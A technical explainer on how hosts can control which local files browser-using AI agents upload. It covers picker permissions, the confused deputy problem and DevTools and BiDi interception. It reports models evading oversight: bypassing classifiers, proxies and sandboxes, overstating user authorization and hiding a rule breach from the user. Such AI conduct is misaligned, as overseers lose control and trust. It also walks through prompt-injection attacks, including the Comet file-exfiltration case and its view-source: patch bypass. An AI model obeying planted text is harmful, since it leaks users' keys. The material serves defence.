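# Controlling which files browser-using AI agents can upload

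## How do websites receive files, and what changes when an AI agent chooses them?

A browser-using agent is a language model that uses a web browser to read pages, follow links, press buttons and fill in forms. It can also attach a document from a disk when a form requires one. The model only produces text. An ordinary program, the host, runs the model, carries out its requests for action (its tool calls) and can refuse any of them. Upload control is how the host decides which files the agent may attach, and to which websites. It is needed because people keep documents they want to send on the same disk as files that must never leave it, and an agent that runs under their account can often open both.

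Suppose Ana asks an agent on her laptop to apply for a job at jobs.example and attach her CV, /home/ana/outbox/cv.pdf. The folder /home/ana/.ssh on the same disk holds her private key, a file she uses to log in to other computers. A thief who got the key could try to log in to them too, so Ana wants the agent to upload the CV but not the key. One of the pages the agent reads contains an instruction to attach the key, hidden from Ana, for example as white text on a white background. Text in a page, message or file that the model wrongly treats as an instruction is usually called prompt injection.

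### An ordinary upload

Without an agent, Ana would go through a sequence that browsers have followed for many years. Its rules are in *The input element*, a chapter of WHATWG's HTML Standard, the common specification for web pages.

1. The application form contains a file input, a page element that holds a list of selected files. The browser draws it as a button. The page can state which file types it wants, but this is a hint: as MDN's *&lt;input type="file"&gt; HTML attribute value* explains, users can in most cases override it in the dialog and pick something else.
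2. Ana clicks the button. The browser requires a recent action by the user, such as a click, before it opens a dialog, and it uses that action up in doing so. A script therefore cannot open one dialog after another on the strength of a single click.
3. The browser shows the file picker, the system dialog in which a person chooses files for a website. Ana opens her outbox folder and selects cv.pdf. If she closes the dialog without choosing, the page receives a cancel event and no file.
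4. The browser adds the file to the input's list and notifies the page through two events, "input" and "change". The page's scripts can now read the file's name, size, type and date of last modification, along with its entire contents.
5. Ana presses the submit button, and the browser sends the file to the server with the rest of the form.

The page does not receive the file's location, /home/ana/outbox. WHATWG forbids path components in the file names a page receives, and a script that reads the field's value gets C:\fakepath\cv.pdf on any computer. The prefix exists for historical reasons. Some old browsers gave pages the full path, which WHATWG describes as a security vulnerability, since it revealed to websites how the user had organized the disk.

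The gap between steps 4 and 5 matters because a page's scripts can read a file as soon as the person selects it. Many people assume that a file stays private until they submit the form, which was roughly true before HTML5. According to Creative Bloq's *Read local files with the File API*, browsers then hid a selected file's contents from scripts, so even a page that only edited pictures had to send them to a server first. MDN's *Using files from web applications* gives working examples of pages that display a thumbnail of an image before any upload, and of scripts that send a file's contents to a server without a form or submit button.

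It is less clear how often pages do this. Roy-Orbison (2020), a contributor to a public discussion of web standards, claimed that upload controls very commonly send a file as soon as they receive it and that forms which wait for the user to submit are the minority, but gave no count. The frequency hardly matters to a defender, because a hostile page can always be built this way. On such a page, if a host lets the agent select the private key and then stops it from pressing "Submit", the page already has the key.

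A web page may be able to read changes made to a file after it was selected. Mozilla's *Firefox 3.6/HTML5 File Objects Security Review* noted that a page could keep reading a selected file, including later edits, for as long as the page stayed open, and that users might not expect this. W3C's *File API* (2026), the current draft of the specification for reading files in web pages, recommends that a file object reflect the file as it was on disk when it was selected, but does not require this because browser makers would find it hard to implement.

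Two other ways of giving a website files also begin with a person's action, as the file input does. A person can drag a file from the desktop onto a page, and scripts then handle it exactly as if it had come through the picker. Chrome for Developers' *The File System Access API* describes a newer interface for editing local files, which starts with a dialog where the user selects a file.

The file goes to a page from a particular origin, which is the combination of scheme, host name and port (such as https, jobs.example and 443) that identifies a website to the browser. Browsers use origins to keep websites apart, and Chromium's *Controlling Access to Powerful Web Platform Features* ties access to sensitive functions to them. A page can embed a frame from another origin, and for historical reasons WHATWG exempts file inputs from a check that stops scripts in such frames from opening most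 other kinds of picker. An upload button in the middle of a jobs.example page may therefore belong to a different website, and that website receives the file.

### The file picker as a grant of permission

Ana gives jobs.example permission to read cv.pdf by choosing it in the picker, and the browser shows no separate permission prompt. This design works because the page has no other way to reach files on her disk. A script can clear a file input, but the browser raises an error if the script tries to write a path into it. W3C likewise bases its security reasoning on the assumption that users themselves have selected every file that page scripts read. Its draft also advises that browsers should typically not expose system-sensitive files, such as password files, to web pages. But this advice is in an informative section marked as provisional, and it allows browsers to block such reads without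 requiring them to. In an ordinary browser, Ana's private key stays out of reach of jobs.example mostly because she would never select it.

In their 2012 paper *User-Driven Access Control*, Roesner, Kohno and colleagues turned this into a general principle. They criticised systems that ask for permissions at installation, when users have no context for the decision, and systems that interrupt with prompts, which users learn to ignore. They proposed granting permission through actions that people already perform. Pressing a camera button would let an application take one picture, just as choosing a file lets it read only that file. In two user studies, with 139 and 186 participants, this approach matched people's expectations better than existing systems did.

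macOS applies the idea to whole applications. An application there may run in a sandbox, an environment in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses that a program can reach. When the application needs a document from elsewhere, as Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox* describes, the operating system displays the open panel in a separate process and extends the sandbox to the item that the person chose. The size of the grant follows the choice. If the person selects a folder, the application gains access to everything inside it, nested folders included.

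A click can grant permission only if it comes from the user, and Roesner and colleagues devoted much of their design to ensuring that it does. Their operating system sends input from the physical keyboard and mouse only to the application in use, and no application can generate fake input for another. The system also keeps a permission button inactive until it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so that a malicious program cannot suddenly place it where the user is already about to click.

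Browser automation deliberately removes that condition. Programmers who test websites need to fill in file inputs without a person at the keyboard, so browsers offer commands for doing this. MDN's *input.setFiles command* documents one that "simulates a file picker dialog". The controlling program supplies absolute paths, and the browser selects those files. An agent's host can use the same commands, and the website has no obvious way to tell whether a person or a program selected the file.

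When an agent supplies a file's path, no person has seen the file's name in a dialog. The agent may also have read the page's text just before it chose the path, so the site's author, who cannot set the path in the file input directly, can put one in the page for the model to find. Unlike a choice in the picker, a path carries no permission. It is a string that anyone can type, and whether it opens a file depends on the rights of the program that uses it.

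### The confused deputy

This problem long predates language models. It is called the confused deputy problem, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a short paper in Operating Systems Review about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold customers time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler had permission to write in that directory so that it could record statistics on its own use. The company's billing records were also stored there. Customers could name a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

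Every component had done what its programmers intended. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare, with no way to indicate which it was using when it opened a file. A deputy, in this sense, is a program that acts with authority it holds for someone else. It is confused when another party can get it to use that authority for a purpose nobody granted it for.

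Hardy found the obvious fix, a check on file names, unsatisfactory. The billing file was not the only sensitive file in SYSX, so a list of forbidden names would have needed an update with every new one, and some customers had legitimate reasons to write there. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to declare which of two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. By the last time Hardy wrote them down, the rules for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". He preferred capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both identify a file and authorise its use. With capabilities, the customer would hand over a reference to a file he could already write to, and the billing file's name alone would not give him access to it. A selection in the file picker comes close to this, because the page receives a particular file together with the right to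 read it and doesn't need to supply a file name.

Ana's agent is a slightly different kind of deputy. At Tymshare, the customer misdirected the compiler's own licence. Ana's agent acts with her authority, since it can open the private key only because she can, and a stranger misdirects it through the text of a page. The compiler also kept its program separate from the file names that customers gave it, whereas the model receives both Ana's request and the stranger's text as language to interpret. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, applies Hardy's analysis to web agents and recommends his remedy, capabilities.

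### Whose disk the agent can reach

A path such as /home/ana/.ssh refers to files on the machine that opens it, so the possible damage depends on where the browser and the program that controls it run. There are four common arrangements.

- An agent built into the user's browser. The browser runs on Ana's laptop under her account, and its picker can already open whatever she can open. Whether the agent can attach those files without her depends on what the browser's maker has allowed.
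- A browser extension. An extension runs inside the browser and normally has no general access to the disk. Its reach grows with the permissions that Ana gives it and with any companion program that she installs beside it.
- A local automation server. A separate program on the laptop controls the browser and offers the model tools for doing so, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect models to tools. Such a program usually has all of Ana's own access to files, including the private key, unless its code or a sandbox restricts it.
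- A remote browser. The browser runs on a provider's machine, and paths refer to that machine's disk. The private key is out of reach because it was never there, but Ana must first copy her CV to the provider, and whatever else lies on the remote disk, such as downloads from earlier tasks, becomes a possible leak. If a program on her laptop drives the remote browser and copies files across on request, the laptop's disk is exposed again.

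Some agents work at a lower level and operate the whole screen. The model receives screenshots and returns mouse movements and keystrokes, so it can open the real file picker and click on a file. Such an agent can reach the disk of whichever computer it operates, which may be Ana's laptop or a virtual machine set up for the purpose. Its host has a harder time controlling uploads than an automation server's host does, because it receives click coordinates or typed characters instead of a list of paths. The operating system may also treat this input as Ana's own. Roesner and colleagues designed their system to exclude this kind of artificial input.

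A local automation server lets the host check the paths of the files an agent wants to upload. *File Upload*, from the documentation for the widely used browser automation toolkit Playwright, describes two tools for this. When a page requests a file, the agent can't use any other tool until it calls the upload tool, either with absolute file paths or with none to cancel the request. A second tool drops files onto pages that accept drag and drop. By default, both tools work only with files inside the MCP workspace roots, the folders set aside for the agent's work, but whoever starts the server can remove this restriction with a single option.

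Playwright's default is a hard limit, a restriction that ordinary code enforces whatever the model decides. A soft limit depends on the model's judgement or training, as when a developer trains a model to decline requests for private keys or instructs it to ignore orders in web pages. If Ana's host accepts uploads only from /home/ana/outbox, it blocks the key even when the model mistakes the hidden text for her request. With only a soft limit, the key stays on the laptop only if the model recognizes that the request isn't hers.

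## Can an agent be trusted to refuse a harmful upload?

An agent can usually be trusted to refuse a harmful upload, but not reliably enough to protect a private key. Recent models resist most planted instructions, and in some 2026 tests no attack succeeded. However, the tests cover a limited set of attacks, and a single successful one is enough to steal a key.

### Files, attackers and mistakes

The files most worth stealing are often small ones that give access to something else. *PerplexedBrowser*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs on an attack against an AI browser, lists configuration files, notes, password lists, forgotten backups and API keys (passwords that programs use to call online services). Many of these files sit in standard places, so an attacker who has never seen Ana's laptop can guess that her private key is in a folder called .ssh.

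Anyone whose text the agent reads can plant an instruction. Even if the owner of jobs.example is honest, an advertiser or an employer who posted a job description there may have hidden one. Emails, shared documents and calendar invitations can also carry instructions. The attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 points out that one text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it. It calls these attacks especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user, as Ana's agent can.

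An agent can also attach the wrong file without an attacker. Ana's outbox might hold an older CV with her salary history, and the agent might pick that one. Or the form might ask for proof of identity, and the agent, trying to finish the job, might attach a passport scan from another folder. A filter that looks for planted instructions would not catch either mistake.

No measured rate for such mistakes is available, but Anthropic has recorded related behaviour. When it monitored its staff's use of Opus 5, it found that the model tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions to finish the user's task in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. In one case, the model fetched a web page with a command-line tool although its instructions forbade this. It mentioned the rule in its written reasoning, argued that it did not apply, and did not tell the user. Anthropic's later *System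 Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. A host that relies on the model's word that Ana approved a file could therefore get a false answer even without an attack.

### The Comet case

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in agent. Zenity's researchers showed that a calendar invitation could make this agent read files on the user's disk and send their contents to a stranger. The user only had to ask Comet to accept the meeting.

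The meeting invitation looked ordinary at a skim. Text further down led the agent, Comet, to a website the researchers controlled, where more instructions presented a search through local folders as part of accepting the meeting. Comet opened the folders through file:// addresses, which browsers use to display files from the computer's own disk. It read a file of dummy credentials, then visited a web address containing the file's contents. The researchers' server recorded the address, including the credentials. In one version of the attack, Comet warned the user after the data had been sent, and in another, which ran in the background, it gave no warning.

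Zenity Labs uses the term "intent collision" for this merging of the user's request and the attacker's instructions into a single plan by the agent. The attack did not exploit a software bug in the usual sense. Any browser can open file:// addresses, which is normally safe because a person has to request them. In Comet, the agent could also request them because of something it had read. The attack did not use a file input, so checking uploads alone would not have stopped the leak.

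The repair took 114 days:

- 22 October 2025: Zenity reported the problem to Perplexity.
- 21 November: Bugcrowd, a platform for vulnerability reports, changed the report's severity to P1, its most serious rating.
- 4 December: Perplexity acknowledged the vulnerability and said that it was working on a fix.
- 23 January 2026: Perplexity issued a first patch.
- 27 January: Zenity confirmed that the original attack failed, but found a way around the patch. Perplexity began work on this the same day.
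- 11 February: Perplexity issued a second patch.
- 13 February: Zenity confirmed that the second patch worked.

The first patch stopped the agent from using file:// addresses in the form the attack had used. Zenity got past it by putting "view-source:" in front of the address, which tells a browser to show the source text of whatever follows. The agent could then browse the user's folders again. The patch probably checked how an address began, and the new address began differently.

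A list of forbidden forms works only if its author has thought of every way to write the same request, and browsers accept many. Tymshare would have had a similar problem with a list of forbidden file names. Listing what the agent may do is safer. If Comet's agent had been able to open only addresses that begin with http or https, the prefixed form would have failed even if nobody had anticipated it. For the same reason, Ana's host should accept only files from her outbox, instead of accepting everything except .ssh.

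Perplexity's final fix is a hard limit in the browser's code that stops the agent from opening local files, although the user still can. Perplexity also made the agent stricter about asking for confirmation before sensitive actions, a measure that Zenity classes as a soft boundary.

The fix removed the agent's access to local files, but the model could still be deceived. CyberScoop's *Researchers discover suite of agentic AI browser vulnerabilities* describes a second attack from the same research, in which Comet took over the user's password manager, to which the user was already signed in. Banning local addresses does not prevent that attack. Four months after the fix, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company LayerX had tricked several AI browsers, including Comet and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, into bypassing their guardrails.

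### How often attacks succeed

Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent follows the planted instructions. This figure means little unless they also state how many tries the attacker had and which defences were on.

Anthropic published detailed figures for browser use in July 2026. Its test has 129 simulated situations, which the company keeps out of training and selects so that the agent always sees the attack. The attacks come from professional red-teamers, who attack systems to test them, and each situation allows ten tries. A program checks whether the planted instruction worked. Anthropic ran the test on the model alone and again with "auto mode", which adds two defences. Probes flag anything the agent reads that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier can block dangerous tool calls before the host carries them out.

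A second Anthropic test covers agents that operate the whole screen. It has 14 situations with 200 attempts each, and an automated tool from the security company Gray Swan carries out the attacks. Anthropic also reports results on the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and screen control, and contains 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models.

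Two other sources are independent of the model developers. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested hand-written attacks on multi-step web tasks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on office work, such as analysing a bond portfolio, with attacks modelled on real incidents. It is not specific to browsers, but it includes newer models.

| Test | Model | Attacker's tries | Defences | Result |
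|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser use (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per situation | Model alone | 3.70% of tries; 11 of 129 situations |
| Browser use | Claude Opus 5 | 10 per situation | Auto mode | 0% of tries; 0 of 129 |
| Browser use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per situation | Model alone | 31.5% of tries; 81 of 129 |
| Browser use | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10 per situation | Auto mode | 0.08% of tries; 1 of 129 |
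| Screen control (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per situation | Model alone | 0.54% of tries; 1 of 14 situations |
| Screen control | Claude Opus 5 | 200 per situation | Probes | 0.25% of tries; 1 of 14 |
| IPI benchmark (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5 | 1, then 15 | No added safeguards | 0.2%, then 2.0% |
| IPI benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1, then 15 | Those of the public service, if any | 3.1%, then 20.0% |
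| Web tasks (Saban) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 140 in all | Model alone; resistance did not depend on the system prompt | 0 of 140 |
| Office tasks (PromptArmor) | Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | None listed | 4.3% |
| Office tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | None listed | 7.6% |
| Office tasks | Claude Opus 5 | 5 | None listed | 10.0% |

(Where Anthropic tested its models with and without extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, the table gives the result with it.)

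The zeros are encouraging, but the samples are small. Saban calculated that 0 successes in 140 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to 2.60%. The same calculation for Anthropic's 0 of 129 situations gives an upper limit of about 2.8%, which holds only if real attacks resemble those in the test.

An agent may not refuse a harmful upload. On the IPI benchmark, 2.0% of attackers who had 15 tries succeeded against Opus 5, but in PromptArmor's test the attack success rate was 10.0% with five tries. The two tests use different tasks and attacks, so a low rate on one is weak evidence of a low rate on the other. Anthropic, which sells the model, and PromptArmor, which sells security, also have opposite interests.

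Resistance also varies with the kind of work. Saban found that models that had resisted every browser attack failed against up to 100% of attacks in a coding test, where the hostile text was in a "skill", a package of instructions that a coding agent loads. He concludes that developers have hardened their models mainly for the browser, the most heavily attacked setting. Anthropic's results also vary by setting, but its models don't always do best in the browser. Mythos 5, its more restricted and in some fields more capable model, failed in 29.7% of browser attempts without safeguards but in only 0.82% of attempts when it operated a screen. A host therefore can't assume that a good browser score will carry over to an agent that also runs commands or reads local documents.

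Small models without defences do much worse. *Silent Egress* (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter model that fetched web pages, and hidden instructions made it send data to the attacker in about 88% of runs. The agent never contacted the attacker's server in 120 runs on harmless pages. But it presumably didn't have the server's address in those runs, so the result doesn't show how often an agent sends the wrong document to a legitimate site.

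Companies are hard to compare because they publish different information. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.5 had one injection test, based on known attacks on connected services, while Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since released more. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely fails when an attack comes directly in the chat, but fails more often when the attack comes through tools and outside content, as Ana's hidden text does.

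A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes how the Chrome team built thousands of imitation websites and served them to its agent under the real sites' addresses. When the team used obviously artificial addresses, the model tended to suspect an evaluation.

None of these rates measures how often planted text makes an agent attach a local file to a web form, and no public test that does has come to light. *WebTrap* (2026), a study of attacks that redirect browser agents mid-task, comes close, with experiments in a "file browser" as well as a web browser. The IPI benchmark includes theft of private data among its attack goals, along with destruction of data and unwanted payments. The Comet attack did take a local file, but it was a demonstration, and Zenity gave no success rate. Until someone runs such a test, the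 general rates are the best available guide to how often Ana's agent would attach the key.

### Repeated exposure

A low success rate per attempt can still produce a high risk over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, that chance passes one half at 69 attempts and reaches about 63% at 100. If a better defence cuts p to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is again about 63%.

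An attempt here means a hostile text that the agent reads. Most pages contain none, so Ana might use her agent for years before it read a hundred. An attacker reaches a hundred much sooner by planting text where many people's agents will read it. The formula then gives the chance that at least one of those people loses a file.

The formula assumes that tries are independent, which is a strong assumption, and published results with several tries show how misleading it can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results for an older model at one, ten and 100 tries, and VentureBeat gives results for Opus 4.6 when it operates a screen. The table below compares the formula's prediction with the measured result. The Opus 5 figures are for the model without added safeguards, and the figures for the browser and screen tests are the share of situations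 in which at least one try succeeded.

| Model and test | Rate per try | Tries | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, screen control | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, browser use | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 8.5% |
| Opus 5, screen control | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

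The measured figure is lower every time because the average combines situations with very different success rates. In the screen test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 15 times in 2,800 tries, all in the same situation. They failed every time in the other 13 situations, with 200 tries in each. The browser test's roughly 48 successes were similarly concentrated in 11 situations, where about four tries in ten succeeded. If Ana's task resembles one of the resistant situations, a hundred attacks may all fail, but a handful could be enough if it resembles one of the weak ones.

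Other departures from independence favour the attacker. Attackers learn from failure, so a later try can have a better chance than an earlier one. They can also practise on accounts they control. Zenity's researchers set up one account as the attacker and another as the victim, and revised the invitation until it worked reliably with many different user requests. They write that it could then be used against the real target in a single attempt.

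This weakens an argument in Anthropic's system card. Anthropic says its tests deliberately favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the target's set-up and risk detection with each attempt. That is reasonable for an agent that a company runs privately, but anyone can install a consumer browser, practise on it and send the victim only the final version of the attack. Zenity does note that the browser's maker might notice this practice.

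Losses can also cluster, because a thousand people may use the same model with the same safeguards, and a text that deceives one copy will probably deceive many of the others. An average attack success rate of 1% could mean that every attack works on one user in a hundred, or that one attack in a hundred works on nearly everyone.

### The case for training and classifiers

Soft limits prevent most of the attacks that reach a model. In Anthropic's browser test, with no other safeguard, 31.5% of attack attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. Auto mode cut the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.08%. A classifier counts as a soft limit here because it is a trained model that an attacker can try to fool, even though ordinary code enforces its decisions.

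An agent can also judge things that a path check cannot. Both CVs in Ana's outbox have acceptable paths, so choosing the one she meant requires understanding her request. So does judging a website's request for a passport scan before it has offered an interview. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes PIPETTE, a method that trains an agent to check before each action whether that action serves the user's request. After this training, common off-the-shelf attacks succeeded in less than half a percent of attempts on average, and one small model completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%. With PromptGuard, a detector that discards any suspicious document whole, the same model completed only 16.19% of users' tasks under one attack.

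The same research shows that training on more attacks does not always protect a model better. The team retrained two versions of a small model, each on successful attacks from a different automated tool. The version trained on 7,132 attacks did worse against new attacks than the one trained on 4,282. In the worst case, attacks succeeded against it on 19 of 40 difficult tasks, compared with 11 for the other version. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection added little variety. A vendor's claim to have trained on thousands of attacks is therefore weak evidence of protection. Attacks on PIPETTE also succeeded on up to 10% of the same 40 tasks when attackers rewrote their text over around 250 tries.

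Several soft defences together are better than one, though perhaps by less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. If the probes and the classifier each missed one attack in ten, and their errors were unrelated, both would miss one in a hundred. Anthropic expects its two layers to fail independently because one examines incoming text and the other examines outgoing actions. But a planted request that looks like a normal part of a job application could get past both for the same reason.

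Opinions differ on how reliable this approach can become. OpenAI wants users eventually to trust its browser agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, but it still describes prompt injection as an open challenge. In December 2025 the company said that such vulnerabilities were "unlikely to ever" be fully solved in AI browsers, CyberScoop reported. After the Opus 5 results, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that the problem might be over for browser agents. The measurements can't settle this, because if the true attack success rate were 0.1% per try, a test with 1,290 independent tries, as many as Anthropic ran, would still show no successful attacks more than a quarter of the time. At that rate, a malicious text read by 10,000 agents would succeed about ten times.

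### The case for hard limits

If the host's path check is correct, it sets a hard limit that blocks the upload of Ana's private key no matter how many times the agent tries. Programmers can also inspect and test a path check directly, whereas they can only sample a model's behaviour. Zenity Labs draws the same conclusion from the Comet case and recommends treating any browser agent as an untrusted component.

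Such limits also block legitimate requests. Comet's agent can no longer open a local file even when the user wants it to. Ana will have to move a document into her outbox before the agent can attach it. That small inconvenience is worth it to protect a private key, but someone who sends dozens of files a day from different folders might well switch the limit off.

Hard limits can also fail. Comet's first patch was ordinary code, and Zenity got around it within four days. The agent program OpenClaw had a flaw in its upload check. A limit on one tool also doesn't restrict the others, as flaws in the browsers built into coding assistants have shown. If Ana's agent can run commands as well as upload files, it could copy the private key into the outbox and attach it from there.

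An agent might try to get around restrictions even without an attacker. During evaluations, Opus 5 tried to get past a network proxy by encoding addresses or using mirror sites. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a vulnerability in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity. A host should expect a capable model to look for another way to upload a file after being refused. The limit therefore has to cover every tool that can reach the file, and the agent must not be able to change the rules or the approved directory's contents without a check.

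Ana's private key should never go to any website, so the host can block its upload without relying on the model's judgement. Her CV should go to some websites but not others, so the model's judgement helps there, and a confirmation prompt may help too.

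## How does a host intercept a file selection?

An automated browser accepts file paths from the program that controls it. If the host is that program, it can check each path before the browser opens the file. The host also has to keep the ordinary file picker from appearing, because the operating system runs that window and the host can't check what happens inside it. In the discussion of whimboo's feature request *Implement "input.fileDialogOpened" event*, a Firefox developer explained that the browser hands the whole dialog to the operating system, so automating it would take separate code for each system.

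### The Chrome DevTools Protocol

Automation programs control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, the same set of messages that Chrome's developer tools use to inspect pages. The program sends commands, and the browser sends back results and events. Chromium (2017) defines the messages for file pickers. With an ordinary upload button, the sequence is as follows.

1. The host sends `Page.setInterceptFileChooserDialog` with `enabled` set to true. From then on, the browser does not show a picker when the page asks for a file.
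2. The agent clicks the upload button, and the browser sends the host a file-selection event, `Page.fileChooserOpened`. It contains an identifier for the frame that asked and a mode, `selectSingle` or `selectMultiple`. If a file input opened the picker, it also contains an identifier for that element, `backendNodeId`.
3. The host works out which website the frame belongs to, gets a path from the model and tests it.
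4. The host sends `DOM.setFileInputFiles` with the element's identifier and a list of paths. The browser selects the files, and the page can read them.

A host should turn interception on as soon as a tab exists, including tabs that a page opens by itself. The documentation for *Page.waitForFileChooser() method* in Puppeteer, a library for controlling browsers, tells programmers to start waiting before the picker opens, because the method will not return one that is already open. Chromium may also move an embedded frame into a separate process, which the protocol treats as a new target with its own messages. Interception has to work there too, so a host's tests should include an upload button in a frame from another website.

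The event contains the frame's identifier but not a web address. To find the frame's origin, the host has to look up the identifier in the descriptions that the browser sends whenever a frame loads a new page. The host should use the origin of the frame that requested the file, which may differ from the one in the address bar.

When a host suppresses the picker, the page receives no result from it. This does no harm if the host supplies a file a moment later, but if the host blocks the upload, the page may keep waiting with its upload panel open. The interception command has an experimental `cancel` option that makes the browser also emit the events that follow a cancelled picker. For a file input, that is presumably the standard `cancel` event.

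The host sets `cancel` in advance, and it applies to every file picker until the host changes it. If `cancel` is on when Ana's agent attaches her CV, the page will receive a cancellation and then a selection. The host can leave `cancel` on while the agent is only reading job advertisements and switch it off when the agent reaches the application form.

A cancellation can also have side effects, because the "cancel" event passes from the file input up through the elements that contain it. A commenter on Mozilla's *input type=file cancel event* expected this to confuse programmers, since a dialog element's cancel event does not do this. For example, a page that closes its application form on any cancel event would close it when the host refused a file.

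`Page.enable`, the command that turns on events for a page, has another experimental option, `enableFileChooserOpenedEvent`, which makes the browser report each file picker even when interception is off. The picker still opens, so the option suits a browser in which Ana chooses the files herself and the host only counts the pickers. The event contains no file names, so the host can detect that a website requested a file but not which one Ana chose.

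Interception also affects the user. If Ana takes over the agent's tab and clicks the upload button herself, no picker appears, so the page looks broken. A host that shares a tab with its user should turn interception off when she takes control and back on before the agent resumes.

### WebDriver BiDi

Unlike Chromium's DevTools Protocol, WebDriver BiDi is a protocol for controlling any browser, though it is still a draft. The 29 June version of W3C's *WebDriver BiDi* (2026) defines an event, `input.fileDialogOpened`, and a command, `input.setFiles`, that work much like Chromium's.

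| | Chrome DevTools Protocol | WebDriver BiDi |
|---|---|---|
| Event | `Page.fileChooserOpened` | `input.fileDialogOpened` |
| Where the request came from | `frameId` | `context`, sometimes with `userContext` |
| Input element | `backendNodeId`, if an input opened the picker | `element`, if an input opened the picker |
| One file or several | `mode` | `multiple` (true or false) |
| Native picker by default | Appears | Appears |
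| Setting that suppresses it | `Page.setInterceptFileChooserDialog` | `unhandledPromptBehavior` |
| Command that supplies files | `DOM.setFileInputFiles` | `input.setFiles` |

MDN's *input.fileDialogOpened event* shows that a program subscribed to this event can pass the element's identifier from it straight to `input.setFiles`. The event's `context` field identifies a tab or frame, and `userContext` identifies a separate browser profile with its own stored data. To learn which website is requesting the file, the program looks up the context in the browser's list of frames, which gives each frame's address. The address does not always reveal the origin, because a blank frame usually inherits the origin of the page that created it. The host should refuse the file if it can't determine the origin.

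Subscribing to the event does not suppress the picker. That depends on the `unhandledPromptBehavior` setting, which the program can send when it starts a session. Its "file" entry has three possible values. "Ignore" leaves the picker open. "Dismiss" closes it, and so does "accept", despite its name. If there is no "file" entry, the browser uses the "default" entry, and if that is missing too, the picker opens. When several programs control the same browser, one session with "accept" or "dismiss" is enough to close the picker for all of them.

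Firefox has sent the event since version 147, but it did not follow this setting when the feature was released. Its first implementation dismissed pickers in every automated session. The replacement picker also intercepted the dialog for saving a file, so automated tests could no longer save anything, as aryx reported in *"save file as" dialog does not open anymore in Firefox frontend tests*. Mozilla then limited dismissal to BiDi sessions in which a hidden preference, `remote.bidi.dismiss_file_pickers.enabled`, is on; it is off by default. jdescottes's request to support the standard setting, *Support "ignore" for "unhandledPromptBehavior" for file pickers*, was still open in March 2026. A host that sends Firefox only the standard setting may therefore receive the event while a real picker also opens on the screen.

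Support in WebKit, Safari's engine, is further behind. *Implement the input.setFiles method* (Moura, 2025), the request to add the command for supplying files, was still marked as new in July 2026. Hosts for Chrome don't depend on BiDi, since they can use the DevTools commands.

### What the model receives when a picker opens

Playwright's MCP server blocks the agent's other tools while a page waits for a file, a condition Playwright calls a modal state. When the agent's click opens a file chooser, the result includes a notice that the chooser is open and that the tool `browser_file_upload` can handle it. In Playwright's example, the model supplies a path, receives a description of the page with the file selected, and then clicks the page's upload button as a separate step.

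Blocking the other tools keeps the model from overlooking the request and submitting an incomplete form. It also fits browser behavior. According to Puppeteer's *FileChooser class*, only one picker can be open at a time, and no later picker will appear until the program accepts or cancels the current one.

A hostile page can exploit the block. Browsers let a page open a file picker only after a recent click, but agents click often, so the page can attach a picker to any button. The agent then can't continue until it calls the upload tool. It can cancel by calling the tool without paths, but the notice doesn't mention this, and a model trying to finish its task might attach a file just to continue. A host can make that less likely by naming the website in the notice and adding that a call without paths cancels the request.

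A host written with the Playwright library receives a similar object for each file picker. Playwright's *FileChooser* lists four methods. Three return the input element, whether it accepts multiple files, and the page it belongs to, and the fourth sets the files. The page is the whole tab, so a host that needs the origin of an embedded frame has to find it through the input element.

### Files that arrive without a picker

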